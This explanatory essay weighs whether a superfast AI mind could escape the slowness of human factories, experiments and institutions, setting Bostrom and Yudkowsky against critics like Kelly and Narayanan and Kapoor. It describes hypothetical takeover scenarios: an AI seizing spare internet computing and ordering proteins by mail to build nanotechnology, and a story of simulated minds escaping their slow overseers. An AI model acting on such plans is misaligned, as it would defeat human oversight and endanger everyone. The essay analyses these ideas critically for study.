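# Could a superfast mind overcome the slowness of human technology?

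## What a superfast mind is and what would be slow around it

A superfast mind is a hypothetical mind that does what a human mind does, but many times faster. Writers usually imagine it as software, either an AI system with human abilities or a whole brain emulation, which is a program that copies the workings of a biological brain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it a speed superintelligence. The mind's speedup factor, s, is how many times faster than a human it thinks. Its subjective time, which is time as the mind experiences it, is calendar time multiplied by s.

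Such a mind would still depend on human factories, laboratories, ships and offices, which would run no faster than before. People have long disagreed about how much this would hold it back. An early essay from the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with smarter-than-human AI, treated the slowness as an initial difficulty that a fast mind would soon overcome. Critics answer that thinking was never in short supply. A third group expects progress to be fast but limited by its slowest steps.

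### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes speed from two other ways a mind could exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

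For some jobs, more copies of a mind are a poor substitute for a faster one. According to the summary, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would. Copies help when a job can be divided into parts, but they lose some of the gain because they have to communicate with each other. Groups do bring a variety of knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

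The speedup factor s measures only speed. A mind with s = 1,000 thinks at a human level but does a thousand years of thinking each calendar year. Whether that much ordinary thought can substitute for better thought is a separate dispute. Bostrom expects that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others.

### Why a large speedup looks physically possible

The usual argument for superfast minds starts by comparing the speed of the brain's components with that of computer hardware. Biological neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. These figures are Bostrom's, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for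 digital agents over biological agents*. He infers that anything the brain does in under a second can take little more than a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by performing an enormous number of operations at once.

One neural spike may do the work of many transistor operations, so transistors that switch ten million times as fast as neurons fire do not imply a mind ten million times as fast. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suppose that each spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million spikes a second, against about a hundred for a fast neuron, which is still a 10,000-fold speedup. They add that the figure covers only passing on a spike.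 Nobody knows how many steps it takes to compute whether a neuron should fire, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand in sequence.

The strongest objection is that chips do no useful thinking in one clock cycle. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online post from when Nvidia's H100 was the latest chip for AI work, describes the delays on the H100's predecessor. A matrix multiplication that made good use of that chip took about 100 microseconds, and a typical language model needed about 200 of these in sequence to produce one token, a word or piece of a word. At 20 milliseconds a token, the model produced 50 tokens a second, which is not far from human reading speed. The same hardware could serve many users at once, but that didn't make the output for each user faster.

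An engineer who works on such chips replied in the discussion that the limit applies only to shared, general-purpose hardware. If every connection in the network had its own circuit, he said, the model could run one to two million times faster than a brain. By his estimate, a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100. The post's author objected that the speed of light would limit so large a machine. Scaled up to 10^15 connections, it would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal could cross it only some 300,000 times a second. The engineer had put the brain's rate at about 1,000 a second, so the advantage would shrink to a factor of 300. The engineer answered that designers would split the machine into many chips, each passing its results to the next. The two did not resolve the disagreement.

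Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) makes the general point that very fast computation has to be small, because its parts must exchange signals within a cycle and light travels only about a foot in a nanosecond. In Bostrom's example, any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange signals within 10 milliseconds. This limits a biological brain to about a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic one could be as large as a dwarf planet. If the electronic brain runs a million times faster, the 10 milliseconds become 10 nanoseconds, and no two parts can be more than 1.5 metres apart. At s = 10,000 the limit is 150 metres, the size of a large building.

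Physics otherwise leaves a good deal of room for faster computing. Sandberg estimates that computing with ordinary molecules is limited to about 10^15 transitions a second, because anything faster would take enough energy to break chemical bonds. He estimates that present computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly. The researcher Kaj Sotala says the processing power a digital mind needs is unknown, but cites 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second as the likeliest range for a brain emulation. Running the emulation a million times faster would multiply that by a million, so even the low end would require about a billion H100 chips, assuming each performs 10^15 operations a second.

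A millionfold speedup may therefore be physically possible, but nobody has built the machines it would require. A speedup of 1,000 or 10,000 times would be much less demanding, and most of the arguments about waiting already apply at those speeds.

### How fast present AI systems work

Today's AI systems are far below such speedups, and on some work they are slower than people. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's models with professionals on 220 office tasks that took the professionals 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 produced its version 90 times faster, but an expert needed 109 minutes to check the result, and graders rated it better than the professional's only 39% of the time. The speedup falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times when the time for checking and redoing the work is included, depending on how often the expert lets the model try again. The older GPT-4o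 was 327 times faster than the professionals, but its work was so much weaker that using it would have slowed the expert down.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 people and four AI agent systems on the same 16 tasks. The agents took 88.3% to 96.6% less time, which makes them roughly 8 to 29 times faster, but their work was worse and some of it used invented data. Agents are slower than human experts when they have to operate software through the screen. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that they took 5 to 50 times as long as experts who had practised the tasks. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that agents take tens of minutes on jobs that an expert finishes in a couple of minutes.

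Companies that use agents often compare them with a different baseline, the time it takes to get a colleague to do the job. Practitioners interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) said that an agent taking five minutes is still more than ten times faster, especially where teams are short of staff. Operators can also pay for more speed. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates how the cost of each token rises as a model produces its tokens faster in sequence. All these figures, which exclude the time needed to check the work, range from fifty times slower than a person to a few hundred times faster. Newer models will have changed them.

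### The arithmetic of waiting

For a mind with speedup factor s, the subjective wait is s × calendar time. Bostrom illustrates two speeds in a passage that the blogger Milan reprints in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000 times human speed an emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million it gets through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. (Eight hours times a million is 913 years, so he has rounded up a little.)

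The same multiplication applies to everything the mind has to wait for. In Bostrom's example, a friend drops a teacup, and a mind at s = 10,000 watches it sink towards the carpet over several hours. A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, so the mind would experience it as closer to an hour and a quarter.

| Calendar time | s = 1,000 | s = 10,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
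| One hour | 6 weeks | 1.1 years | 114 years |
| Two-day delivery | 5.5 years | 55 years | 5,500 years |
| Three-month production run | 250 years | 2,500 years | 250,000 years |
| Calendar time for one subjective year to pass | 8.8 hours | 53 minutes | 31.5 seconds |

The figures show how much thinking the mind could do before the parcel arrives, and the disagreement is about how useful that thinking would be. Whether the mind would find these waits tedious matters little here.

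### Four kinds of slowness

Physical and biological processes make up the first kind. Cells grow and chemicals react at the same rate however fast the experimenter thinks. Even signals travelling at close to light speed would seem slow. A message takes about 24 milliseconds to cross 5,000 kilometres of optical fibre, which a mind at s = 1,000,000 would experience as more than six hours. Sandberg explains that sampling more often doesn't always help either, because a faster sensor collects less light or sound in each sample, until random noise hides the signal.

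Manufacturing and transport are slow mainly because of how people have built them. Sandberg notes that large machinery responds to commands after a delay, which for many systems grows in proportion to size, and a faster controller waits more of its own cycles for each movement. This supports Bostrom's suggestion that a fast mind might cope partly by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world. With today's equipment, a delivery or a production run is a fixed-rate process, meaning it takes the same calendar time however fast anyone thinks.

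Computers would be slow too, because a mind that runs on fast hardware does not speed up the other computers it uses as tools. At s = 1,000,000, a 2-gigahertz processor completes 2,000 cycles per subjective second, and a one-hour simulation takes 114 subjective years. This limits how far the mind could use simulations in place of experiments.

The last kind is people and institutions. At s = 1,000, an email reply that takes an hour arrives after about six subjective weeks, and a permit that takes a year arrives after a thousand subjective years. Sandberg observes that the slowest participant in any interaction sets the overall speed, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with each other. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid AI progress would also force whole societies to make decisions on a far shorter timescale than people designed their institutions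 for.

Most real projects mix all four. A new drug needs cell cultures, equipment that somebody has to make and ship, computer analysis and a regulator's approval. Speeding up one of these doesn't speed up the others.

### Amdahl's law

Engineers have a formula for this situation. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in an argument about adding processors to a computer, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. Let p be the share of the job that is thinking, and let the whole job take one unit of time. Thinking now takes p/s instead of p, and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new gives:

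speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. If thinking makes up half the job, even an infinitely fast thinker can only halve the total time. If thinking makes up 99% of the job, a mind with s = 1,000 finishes about 91 times as fast, and raising s to 1,000,000 increases that only to about 100 times.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives the example of a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 0.2 hours. The hour in the shop stays the same, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours and is 2.5 times faster. In the formula, travel takes the place of thinking, with p = 2/3 and s = 10. No vehicle could make the trip more than 3 times faster.

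Much the same is true of the office tasks in *GDPval*. An expert who gives GPT-5 one try at a task, and redoes the work if it falls short, finishes 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone. If GPT-5 answered instantly, with no change in quality, that would rise only to about 1.14 times, because the expert spends nearly all the remaining time checking and redoing the work.

The formula treats the slow part of the job as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a fast mind could shorten it by thinking its way to needing fewer experiments and finding quicker ways to run the rest. In the shopping example, cutting the hour in the shop to thirty minutes doubles the limit on the gain from 3 to 6, with no change to the car.

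## The view that the difficulties are only initial

The Singularity Institute's early essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity* treated slow human technology as an initial difficulty. It says that even humans "could probably solve those difficulties given hundreds of years to think about it". A superfast mind would do hundreds of years of thinking almost at once, and a smarter one might not need that much.

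The quoted words come secondhand from *Thinkism*, an essay that Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published on his blog The Technium on 29 September 2008. Kelly quoted the words to criticize them and linked to the institute's website. The institute was founded in July 2000, according to *The Plan to Singularity*, an early planning document, so its essay appeared between then and September 2008. Yudkowsky, who helped found the institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), has defended versions of the argument ever since.

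### The argument in steps

One sentence leaves a good deal unsaid. Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The slowness of human technology sets a fast mind certain problems, and these have solutions that the mind could reach from equipment that already exists.
2. Humans with hundreds of years to think would probably find those solutions.
3. A superfast mind gets hundreds of years of thought within days.
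4. A mind that is also smarter than a human needs fewer years.
5. So the slowness of human technology would hold such a mind back only briefly.

With a large enough speedup, a mind could do centuries of thinking within days. Three hundred subjective years take 2.6 hours at s = 1,000,000 and 11 days at s = 10,000. At s = 1,000 they take 110 days, which is still short by the standards of human technology.

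Whether the solutions exist is an empirical question about physics, chemistry and engineering. There may be no quick way to get from today's laboratories to much faster ones, however much thought goes into finding one. Whether humans would find the solutions in a few centuries is also an empirical question, and history offers no direct test because no group of people has ever spent centuries thinking about an engineering problem without also trying things out. A smarter mind would need less time almost by definition, if "smarter" means better at solving such problems, but this doesn't establish how much less.

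The main problem with this argument is the word "solve." If it means working out a plan, the conclusion doesn't follow, because somebody still has to carry the plan out. If it means ending up with working technology, humans who had hundreds of years would spend much of that time building and testing, whereas a superfast mind would have hundreds of years only for thinking and a few days for everything else.

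The argument therefore needs another premise, that carrying out the plan takes little calendar time. If a project requires T years of human-speed thinking and D years of making, shipping and testing, one after the other, then

calendar time = T/s + D

As in Amdahl's law, a large s shortens only the thinking time. With T = 300 and D = 2, a mind with s = 1,000,000 needs two years and 2.6 hours. The conclusion follows only if "solve" means finding a plan with a small D, starting from the tools that exist. This gives the fast mind a definite task for its centuries of thinking. It is also a harder task than ordinary invention, since human inventors rarely have much reason to minimise waiting no matter how much thought that takes.

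The argument is narrower than Kelly took it to be, because "those difficulties" are the ones a fast mind has in getting started. Kelly read the sentence as a claim about problems in general, and objected that nobody can cure cancer or ageing by thought alone. But the mind would need to solve only one problem, how to get faster tools, if it could then use them on the rest.

### Rapid infrastructure

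Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, centres his version on that one problem. He expects a fast mind to aim first for what he calls rapid infrastructure, meaning a way to act on the outside world on a large scale and fast enough to suit the mind. At a millionfold speedup, a week spent waiting for human factories and couriers would last about 19,000 subjective years. Better tools would let the mind do whatever else it wanted sooner.

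His main candidate is molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical kind of manufacturing in which tiny machines assemble products from individual atoms or molecules. He chooses it because the machines' basic operations would be fast and because atoms are a ready supply of precise parts. The machines could use these parts to copy themselves, so their number could grow exponentially. Scientists dispute whether such machines are possible.

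The proposed route to them uses proteins ordered by mail. In the passage that Kelly quotes from the institute's essay, the mind takes over spare computing power on the internet and works out how to design proteins, the large molecules that carry out most of the functions of living cells. It orders some from commercial laboratories that make them to customers' specifications. A courier delivers them two days later, and once mixed they assemble themselves into a simple device that can help to build a better one. The whole process, which Yudkowsky's chapter imagines taking about a week, uses the slow human economy only for one small order.

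That timetable allows time to make and deliver the molecules, but none for designs that fail. If the mind needed five rounds of orders, each taking a week, it would finish in five weeks. A hundred rounds would take about two years, which is slow for the mind but very fast for developing a new kind of manufacturing. The argument therefore holds even with a fair number of failures, provided that each round is short and the rounds eventually produce a working design.

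Yudkowsky presents this route as something he happened to think of, not as a prediction, and supposes that he might think of a better one himself given 19,000 years. A fast mind might combine existing technologies in ways nobody has considered. He compares such a mind to an intruder who gains full control of a computer system by combining several minor flaws, and who tries another way in when one is blocked.

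This reply has some force, because many unlikely routes can together make success likely. If ten independent routes each had a 10% chance of working, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would work. But the routes are not independent if they all lead to molecular machines, because all ten would fail if such machines were impossible. Yudkowsky leaves room for other forms of rapid infrastructure, but the chapter's argument for speed is mostly about nanotechnology.

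If the mind did get its rapid infrastructure, it would escape the limit in Amdahl's law, which treats the slow part of a job as fixed. A hundred consecutive projects that each need a year of making and testing would take a century with today's tools, even if the thinking took no time. But if the first project took its full year and produced tools a thousand times as fast, the other 99 would take 36 days in total. The difficulties are "initial" in the sense that the mind is held to human speed only until it has replaced the human tools. This example assumes that the new tools speed up every later project, but a project that involves watching a human patient for a year would still take a year.

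Yudkowsky cared about the length of that first stage because, if it is short, the first mind to reach some threshold of intelligence may decide what happens to everyone else before anyone can respond. He concluded that its builders would have to get its goals right beforehand. He also recommended the conservative engineering assumption that the AI has absolute power, because a design that is safe only while the AI remains weak is a bad design. This precaution requires only that rapid infrastructure be a serious possibility, but a forecast that it would arrive within a week would need evidence about chemistry and manufacturing, which the chapter does not supply.

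### A fast civilisation in a slow world

On 22 May 2008 Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a short story told from the point of view of the fast minds. The people in it are much like us but cleverer, with an average IQ that would be 140 on our scale. One in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein, compared with one in a million in our world.

One night the stars begin to change. Some become brighter and others dimmer, always by a factor of exactly 256, and about one star changes every second as seen from Earth. The stars lie at very different distances, so the light must have left them at very different times to arrive in this regular sequence. The changes are less well synchronised when viewed through telescopes in high orbit, which suggests that whatever is responsible timed them for the Earth. Most people immediately think of a message in binary code. More careful thinkers warn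 that this assumes too much, and almost all of the planet's brainpower turns to the question.

The humans learn that their universe is a simulation on a computer, and that the computer's owners, who sent the signals, live far more slowly than they do. Data from outside arrives in small amounts with long gaps between. The humans use the gaps to work out the physics of the outside world, and eventually use the owners' technology to build fast machines there. By then three days have passed outside and half a billion years inside.

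The story is Yudkowsky's answer to anyone who thinks that a slow supply of information would keep a fast mind harmless. A reader who identifies with the humans can see that they would use the time between signals to go over the old data, prepare for what might come next and look for ways to act. In Rational Animations' animated film of the story, *That Alien Message* (2024), the slow trickle of bits likewise illustrates the advantages that a superintelligence could have even under severe constraints. Yudkowsky also draws a separate, more contentious lesson about how little data a good reasoner needs.

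The story favours the fast side. Its humans get half a billion years in three days, a speedup of about 60 billion. At s = 1,000,000, three days would give them about 8,200 years, and at s = 1,000 only about eight. They are also a civilisation of unusually clever people, so their advantage comes from numbers and quality as well as speed. And the author decides what physics permits in the outside world. The story makes it easier to imagine how a fast mind might use a long wait, but it cannot show that there is a quick way to avoid the wait in our own world.

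### Making the experiments faster

Kelly argued that the physical world limits the speed of discovery, because experiments on living cells and in particle colliders take time to produce results. *Think Twice*, an essay that a blog reposted without its author's name on 31 January 2013, is a long reply to him. It divides the dispute into two questions: how much data a given mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments have to take as long as they do now.

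The author argues that a more intelligent or more specialised mind needs less data. In one study, half the respondents recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, which takes only about 168 bits to describe. Few people would have guessed that so little data was enough. The author suggests that scientific breakthroughs might also need less data than we suppose, and adds that people have often been slow to use the data they already had.

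The Napoleon example supports less than this. It shows that human intuition is a poor guide to how much information a judgement requires. But the people in the study already knew Napoleon's face, so they needed only enough information to pick it out from the other faces they knew. The right explanation of how cells age may not be among those a scientist already knows.

The author's larger claim is that a superintelligence could speed up experimental work by running each experiment faster, making experiments smaller and more efficient, doing many at once and choosing the most useful ones. A research programme takes roughly as long as the number of successive rounds of experiments multiplied by the length of each round. Faster and smaller experiments shorten each round, and running experiments in parallel or choosing them better reduces the number of rounds.

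Some physics experiments can be sped up by making them smaller. One proposal is to replace the weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a cell-sized grain of diamond dropped inside a microscopic vacuum chamber, thousands of times in the time the original experiment takes to run once. Fall time is proportional to the square root of the height, so a fall that is a thousand times quicker has to be a million times shorter. The tower's 56 metres would become 56 micrometres, about the width of a hair. This would be difficult to engineer, but it is possible under the physics of falling.

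Biological experiments are harder to speed up by working at a smaller scale. Cells are already small, and studying ten instead of a million saves material but does not make any of them divide sooner. The author proposes artificial networks of chemicals that would imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. Such a network might well be useful, but someone would have to check it against real cells, which would be no faster than before.

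Researchers already run many experiments at once. The essay describes a robotic system for testing chemicals that ran 1,536 experiments simultaneously, each with 23 billionths of a litre of the test substance. It also describes hypothetical warehouses of these machines running hundreds of millions of experiments together. Each experiment would take just as long, but researchers would need fewer rounds, as long as they could decide what to test without waiting for earlier results.

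The author supposes that a higher intelligence might choose its experiments better, learning from ten what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. These numbers are an illustration, not a finding. If each experiment takes a week and they run in sequence, a thousand take 19 years and ten take ten weeks. If none of the thousand depends on the others, the robotic system could run them all at once in a single week. A superfast mind could therefore spend nearly all its time waiting and still make very fast progress in calendar time.

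The author also thinks that a mind can sometimes avoid slow experiments by changing the problem. Kelly assumed that conquering death would require a thorough understanding of how cells age. The author replies that it might be enough to repair the damage of ageing faster than it builds up, which could require much less knowledge. If that is right, a good choice of goal might save more time than any improvement in laboratory equipment. Some delay would remain, because directly proving that a treatment extends people's lives would still mean following them for years. The author admits that nobody can say with confidence whether a superintelligence would succeed.

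Simulation is also an important part of the reply. Once experiments have confirmed part of a model, a fast mind could use that part at its own speed, much as engineers now design bridges by calculation. The author concedes that physical experiments would have to come first. The detailed simulations in the essay also run on "futuristic nanocomputers", which the superintelligence would have to build. A mind still trying to get its first fast tools could not count on having these computers, so simulation on this scale seems more likely to follow rapid infrastructure than to help create it.

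The author cites the Second World War as a precedent. Radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared within six years. The author estimates that the rate of innovation was three to four times that of a similar period before the war, and attributes this to more money, more scientists, harder work and closer contact between talented people, all of which an AI could have in abundance by copying itself and working without rest.

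The precedent is real but modest. The author calls the figure subjective, and engineers had working radar and jet engines before the war began. A speedup of three or four times shows that peacetime research was not already going as fast as physical processes allowed. But it is far less than a factor of a thousand, and the war effort achieved it with factories and workers as well as thought.

### The view in 2025

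Yudkowsky and Soares's recent statement of the view, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, is more guarded. They concede that a civilisation of minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. Even very intelligent reasoners must sometimes wait for results, and if they think fast enough, they will be limited by how quickly they can act and take in information, and by how long their plans take to unfold.

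They argue that those limits would not stay where they are. In their example, a civilisation is full of copies of Marie Curie, John von Neumann and other exceptional people, all running at 10,000 times our speed. Its members would notice that they spent most of their time waiting for experiments, and would work on reducing the wait. They might find quicker tests, get by with fewer of them, and build devices that took instructions directly from a fast mind, so that it no longer depended on people to carry them out. Such devices come close to the rapid infrastructure of 2008, but the supplement gives no timetable for them.

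They cite the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the full sequence of human DNA, as an example of people doing the same thing at ordinary speed. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, they worked at least five and a half times as fast in those two years as in the eleven before.

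The example fits the claim that people can remove a bottleneck once they concentrate on it. But the project still took thirteen years, and the quick stage came only after people had spent eleven years improving the methods and machines. A superfast mind could have shortened the time spent thinking. It is unclear how much time it could have saved on developing and testing the equipment, which is the same question about D that the institute's original sentence left open.

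Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the need for experimental data would probably constrain an AI much less than people tend to assume. They do not estimate how much it would slow an AI down, but technology could still change very fast despite some slowing. If minds a thousand times faster than ours sped up technology only a hundredfold, they would still make a century of progress in a year.

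## The view that thinking is not what is missing

Kelly wrote *Thinkism* to tell his readers that they need not worry about the Singularity, the idea that machines smarter than people would set off technological progress too fast for anyone to foresee. He wrote in The Technium that nothing in the universe or in our minds appears to rule out a machine as smart as a human, and that probably nothing rules out a smarter one. He thought a smarter machine might arrive by 2045, the latest date he had heard for the Singularity, or long before, but that "not much" would happen the day after it did.

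Kevin Kelly uses the name "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He thought people who believed this had confused intelligence with work. Curing cancer or building a fusion reactor also requires people to run experiments, build prototypes and watch some of them fail, and thinking faster does not get that work done.

### What Kelly says thought cannot supply

Some of the necessary data do not exist yet. Kelly gives the example of how cells age, which nobody knows and no mind could discover just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Suppose that two theories of ageing both fit every published result. A mind could study those results for a million subjective years without learning which theory is right. It could work out which experiment would distinguish the theories, but somebody would then have to run it.

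Kelly goes further and claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would know nothing new without a particle collider. That is too strong, since scientists sometimes make discoveries in old data, as *Think Twice* pointed out in reply. A superfast mind could learn everything the existing data had to offer before it had to wait for more, though nobody knows how much that is.

Kelly also says that experiments on living things take days at the very least, and often months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He expects that conquering death would take many generations of experiments on other organisms before any on humans, but he does not estimate how many would have to be done in sequence. Ten successive studies that each follow mice through a lifespan of two to three years would take 20 to 30 years, while ten rounds of week-long tests on cell cultures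 would take ten weeks. His objection is therefore strongest for problems like ageing, where the results that matter are slow to appear.

Simulation offers only a partial way round both difficulties. Kelly agrees that people will simulate atoms and cells on computers, and that the simulations can run faster than the real thing. But researchers have to check a simulation against whatever it represents, and the check can go no faster than the real process. To confirm that a model correctly predicts a drug's effects over ten years, they need patients who have taken the drug for ten years. This seriously delays the first reliable model, but not later uses of it.

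### What his later essays add

Kelly returned to the question in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), where he argues that a simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. Simplified models are still useful, he says, because they help researchers choose the most promising lines of work.

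He also applies the argument to intelligence. If inventing a better mind takes experiments and trial and error, an AI could not produce a series of ever smarter successors by thinking alone. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* offers a reply. Better algorithms have historically made AI experiments and training runs more efficient, so an AI doing this research might keep shortening the experiments it had to wait for. This reply is plausible for experiments that run on computers, but it doesn't apply to experiments on cells.

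In the 2017 essay, Kelly also questions whether a superfast humanlike mind could exist. He argues that two computing systems made of very different materials will not be equivalent in real time, and that only humanlike tissue would produce very humanlike thought. An AI running on silicon would then be alien to us, however fast it was. He does not estimate how much slower silicon would be at imitating a brain, so it remains open whether faster chips could make up the difference. His case about experiments does not depend on this argument, since an alien mind would have to wait just as long for the cells in an experiment.

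In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, also on The Technium, he adds that people overrate IQ even within science. Imaginative researchers often succeed where the smartest do not, and sometimes researchers succeed by repeating an experiment until it works. A superfast mind could be very persistent in its thinking, but repeating experiments takes laboratory time.

In *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), Kelly writes that language models are already far better than people at one kind of thinking, the kind based on book knowledge. He thinks they still lack a reliable sense of how the physical world behaves and the ability to keep learning from their mistakes. He considers this inability to keep learning a major reason why AI agents had not replaced human workers. His criticism applies to the AI systems of early 2026. A superfast mind would be able to learn from its mistakes as people do, but it would still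 have to wait to discover them.

### Practice and feedback

Michael Littman, a computer scientist, reached a similar view through his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, an interview from his time as a professor at Rutgers University, he said there was essentially zero probability that a human-level AI would make itself massively superhuman within hours or days. He argued that intelligence involves experimenting with the world to see what works, and that anything short of the real world is an approximation, which is excellent for proposing solutions but not good enough to evaluate them.

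This is more exact than Kelly's account of what a superfast mind would gain. Such a mind could produce a great many proposals in almost no calendar time, but its progress would depend on how quickly it could test them. Having many proposals would be valuable if it could test thousands at once, but if it could test only one a year, it would gain only by choosing that one well.

Littman's rule has exceptions, because a computer can sometimes do the whole evaluation, as when it checks every step of a formal mathematical proof. In the discussion below the interview, one reader suggested that parts of physics and engineering are also exceptions, and gave the example of protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes its shape. He said that scientists had already stated the folding problem in formal terms, and that a machine that could solve it efficiently might develop nanotechnology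 faster than humans. Another reader answered that the formal models are not always accurate, and that the calculations are so difficult that it is hard to find out where the models fail. A mind following the Singularity Institute's route, which begins with designing proteins, could therefore solve the formal problem perfectly and still receive proteins that did not work.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues in more detail, and from practice, against people who expect AI systems to surpass humans at everything soon after taking over AI research, without leaving the data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed predicts that an isolated AI would keep raising its test scores while hardly improving at the real tasks.

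Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice. To practise, an AI needs either the chance to do a task or records of people doing it, and for most kinds of work AI companies have neither. They mostly have description, commentary and advice. Reed compares training on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Computer programming is the main exception, because the text that programmers write is the work itself. Reed adds that a better AI's ability to learn more from each example would not help where there are no examples.

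Reed gives two reasons why simulated practice would not fill the gap. First, an AI cannot tell whether what succeeds in a simulation would succeed in reality. Even in programming, he says, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test of fixing software faults. Second, and he calls this more speculative, some of the information does not exist until people act. Customers reveal what they want by what they choose, so a simulator would have to guess preferences that nobody has yet expressed. Reed takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek and notes that Ludwig von Mises had it first.

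Reed illustrates the problem with *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy before each game, and the plan is worthless about five minutes after the game starts. A superfast mind's long-considered plan might well fail in the same way when the mind first tried to carry it out. But the mind could also think during the game. If the other players took five minutes over their turns, a mind with s = 1,000 would have three and a half subjective days to revise its plan before the next move. Reed's example shows that preparation can be nearly useless, but it does not show that speed is useless.

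Reed considers a related objection, that the AI might leave the data centre with few practical skills but a superhuman ability to acquire them. He doubts that it could develop that ability in isolation, because it would need to try different ways of learning on varied real problems to find out which was best. He may be right about an AI that designs its own learning method, but the argument is less convincing for an emulation of a human brain, which would start with a method that evolution had already tested. The emulation would still need practice, but humans learn new jobs in months or years, and many copies could learn different jobs at the same time.

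Reed admits that his claim about the missing data is partly a guess. He also allows that an AI company might recreate parts of the economy for itself, for example by building factories and recording the workers, but he expects this to take time and a lot of money.

### From invention to use

Kelly argues in *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025) that even an AI with every necessary skill would change little until people used it. He estimates that organisations and households would need five to ten years to absorb the AI that already existed, even if nobody improved it further. Companies have to reorganise their work to use AI, as they did a century ago for electric motors and telephones, rather than simply add AI systems as they would extra staff.

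Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, build a general theory on this kind of delay. The two computer scientists call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so its effects could still be large. They divide technological progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives a legal example. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

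A later guide to the essay, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, splits diffusion into two parts. Individual users have to learn how to use a product, and organisations and laws may have to change around it. Each part limits how fast diffusion can happen. Users' habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while institutional reform is much less certain. They point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of failing to modernise it is enormous.

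The theory is essentially Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. Better AI speeds up invention but leaves the later stages as they were. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even within a single workplace, AI tends to speed up parts of the work that weren't holding it up. Earlier technologies have already brought the easy gains, so regulation or some other outside constraint is often the remaining bottleneck. In competitive fields, the gains may also cancel out. If AI helps the lawyers on both sides of a case write more, neither side is necessarily better off.

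They think slow adoption will also hold back AI itself. Narayanan told a World Bank conference that AI had finished learning from the internet and now had to learn by doing, and he cited self-driving cars, which took decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes the theory to mean that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the results of the last. It also reports the reply that an AI that had become extremely good at programming might have developed general skills that let it advance in other fields with little feedback. Reed's argument from practice also depends on how well skills carry over from one field to another. If they carry over well, better AI could arrive without waiting for the economy, though companies would still need time to adopt it.

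Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the effects of AI will unfold over decades, even if its abilities advance quickly. Most of the limits lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They add that many of these limits should lie outside it. Their forecast is therefore partly a recommendation, and the pace would depend partly on whether people followed it.

### How slow the remaining steps would be

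Kelly set out to refute the idea of an instant transformation, and he succeeds. He says there will be no instant discoveries in the first minute, hour, day or even year after a smarter machine appears. In the formula from the previous section, calendar time = T/s + D, he shows that D, the time for making and testing things, is greater than zero. To rule out a transformation within ten years, he would have to show that D is more than ten years, but he does not try to estimate D.

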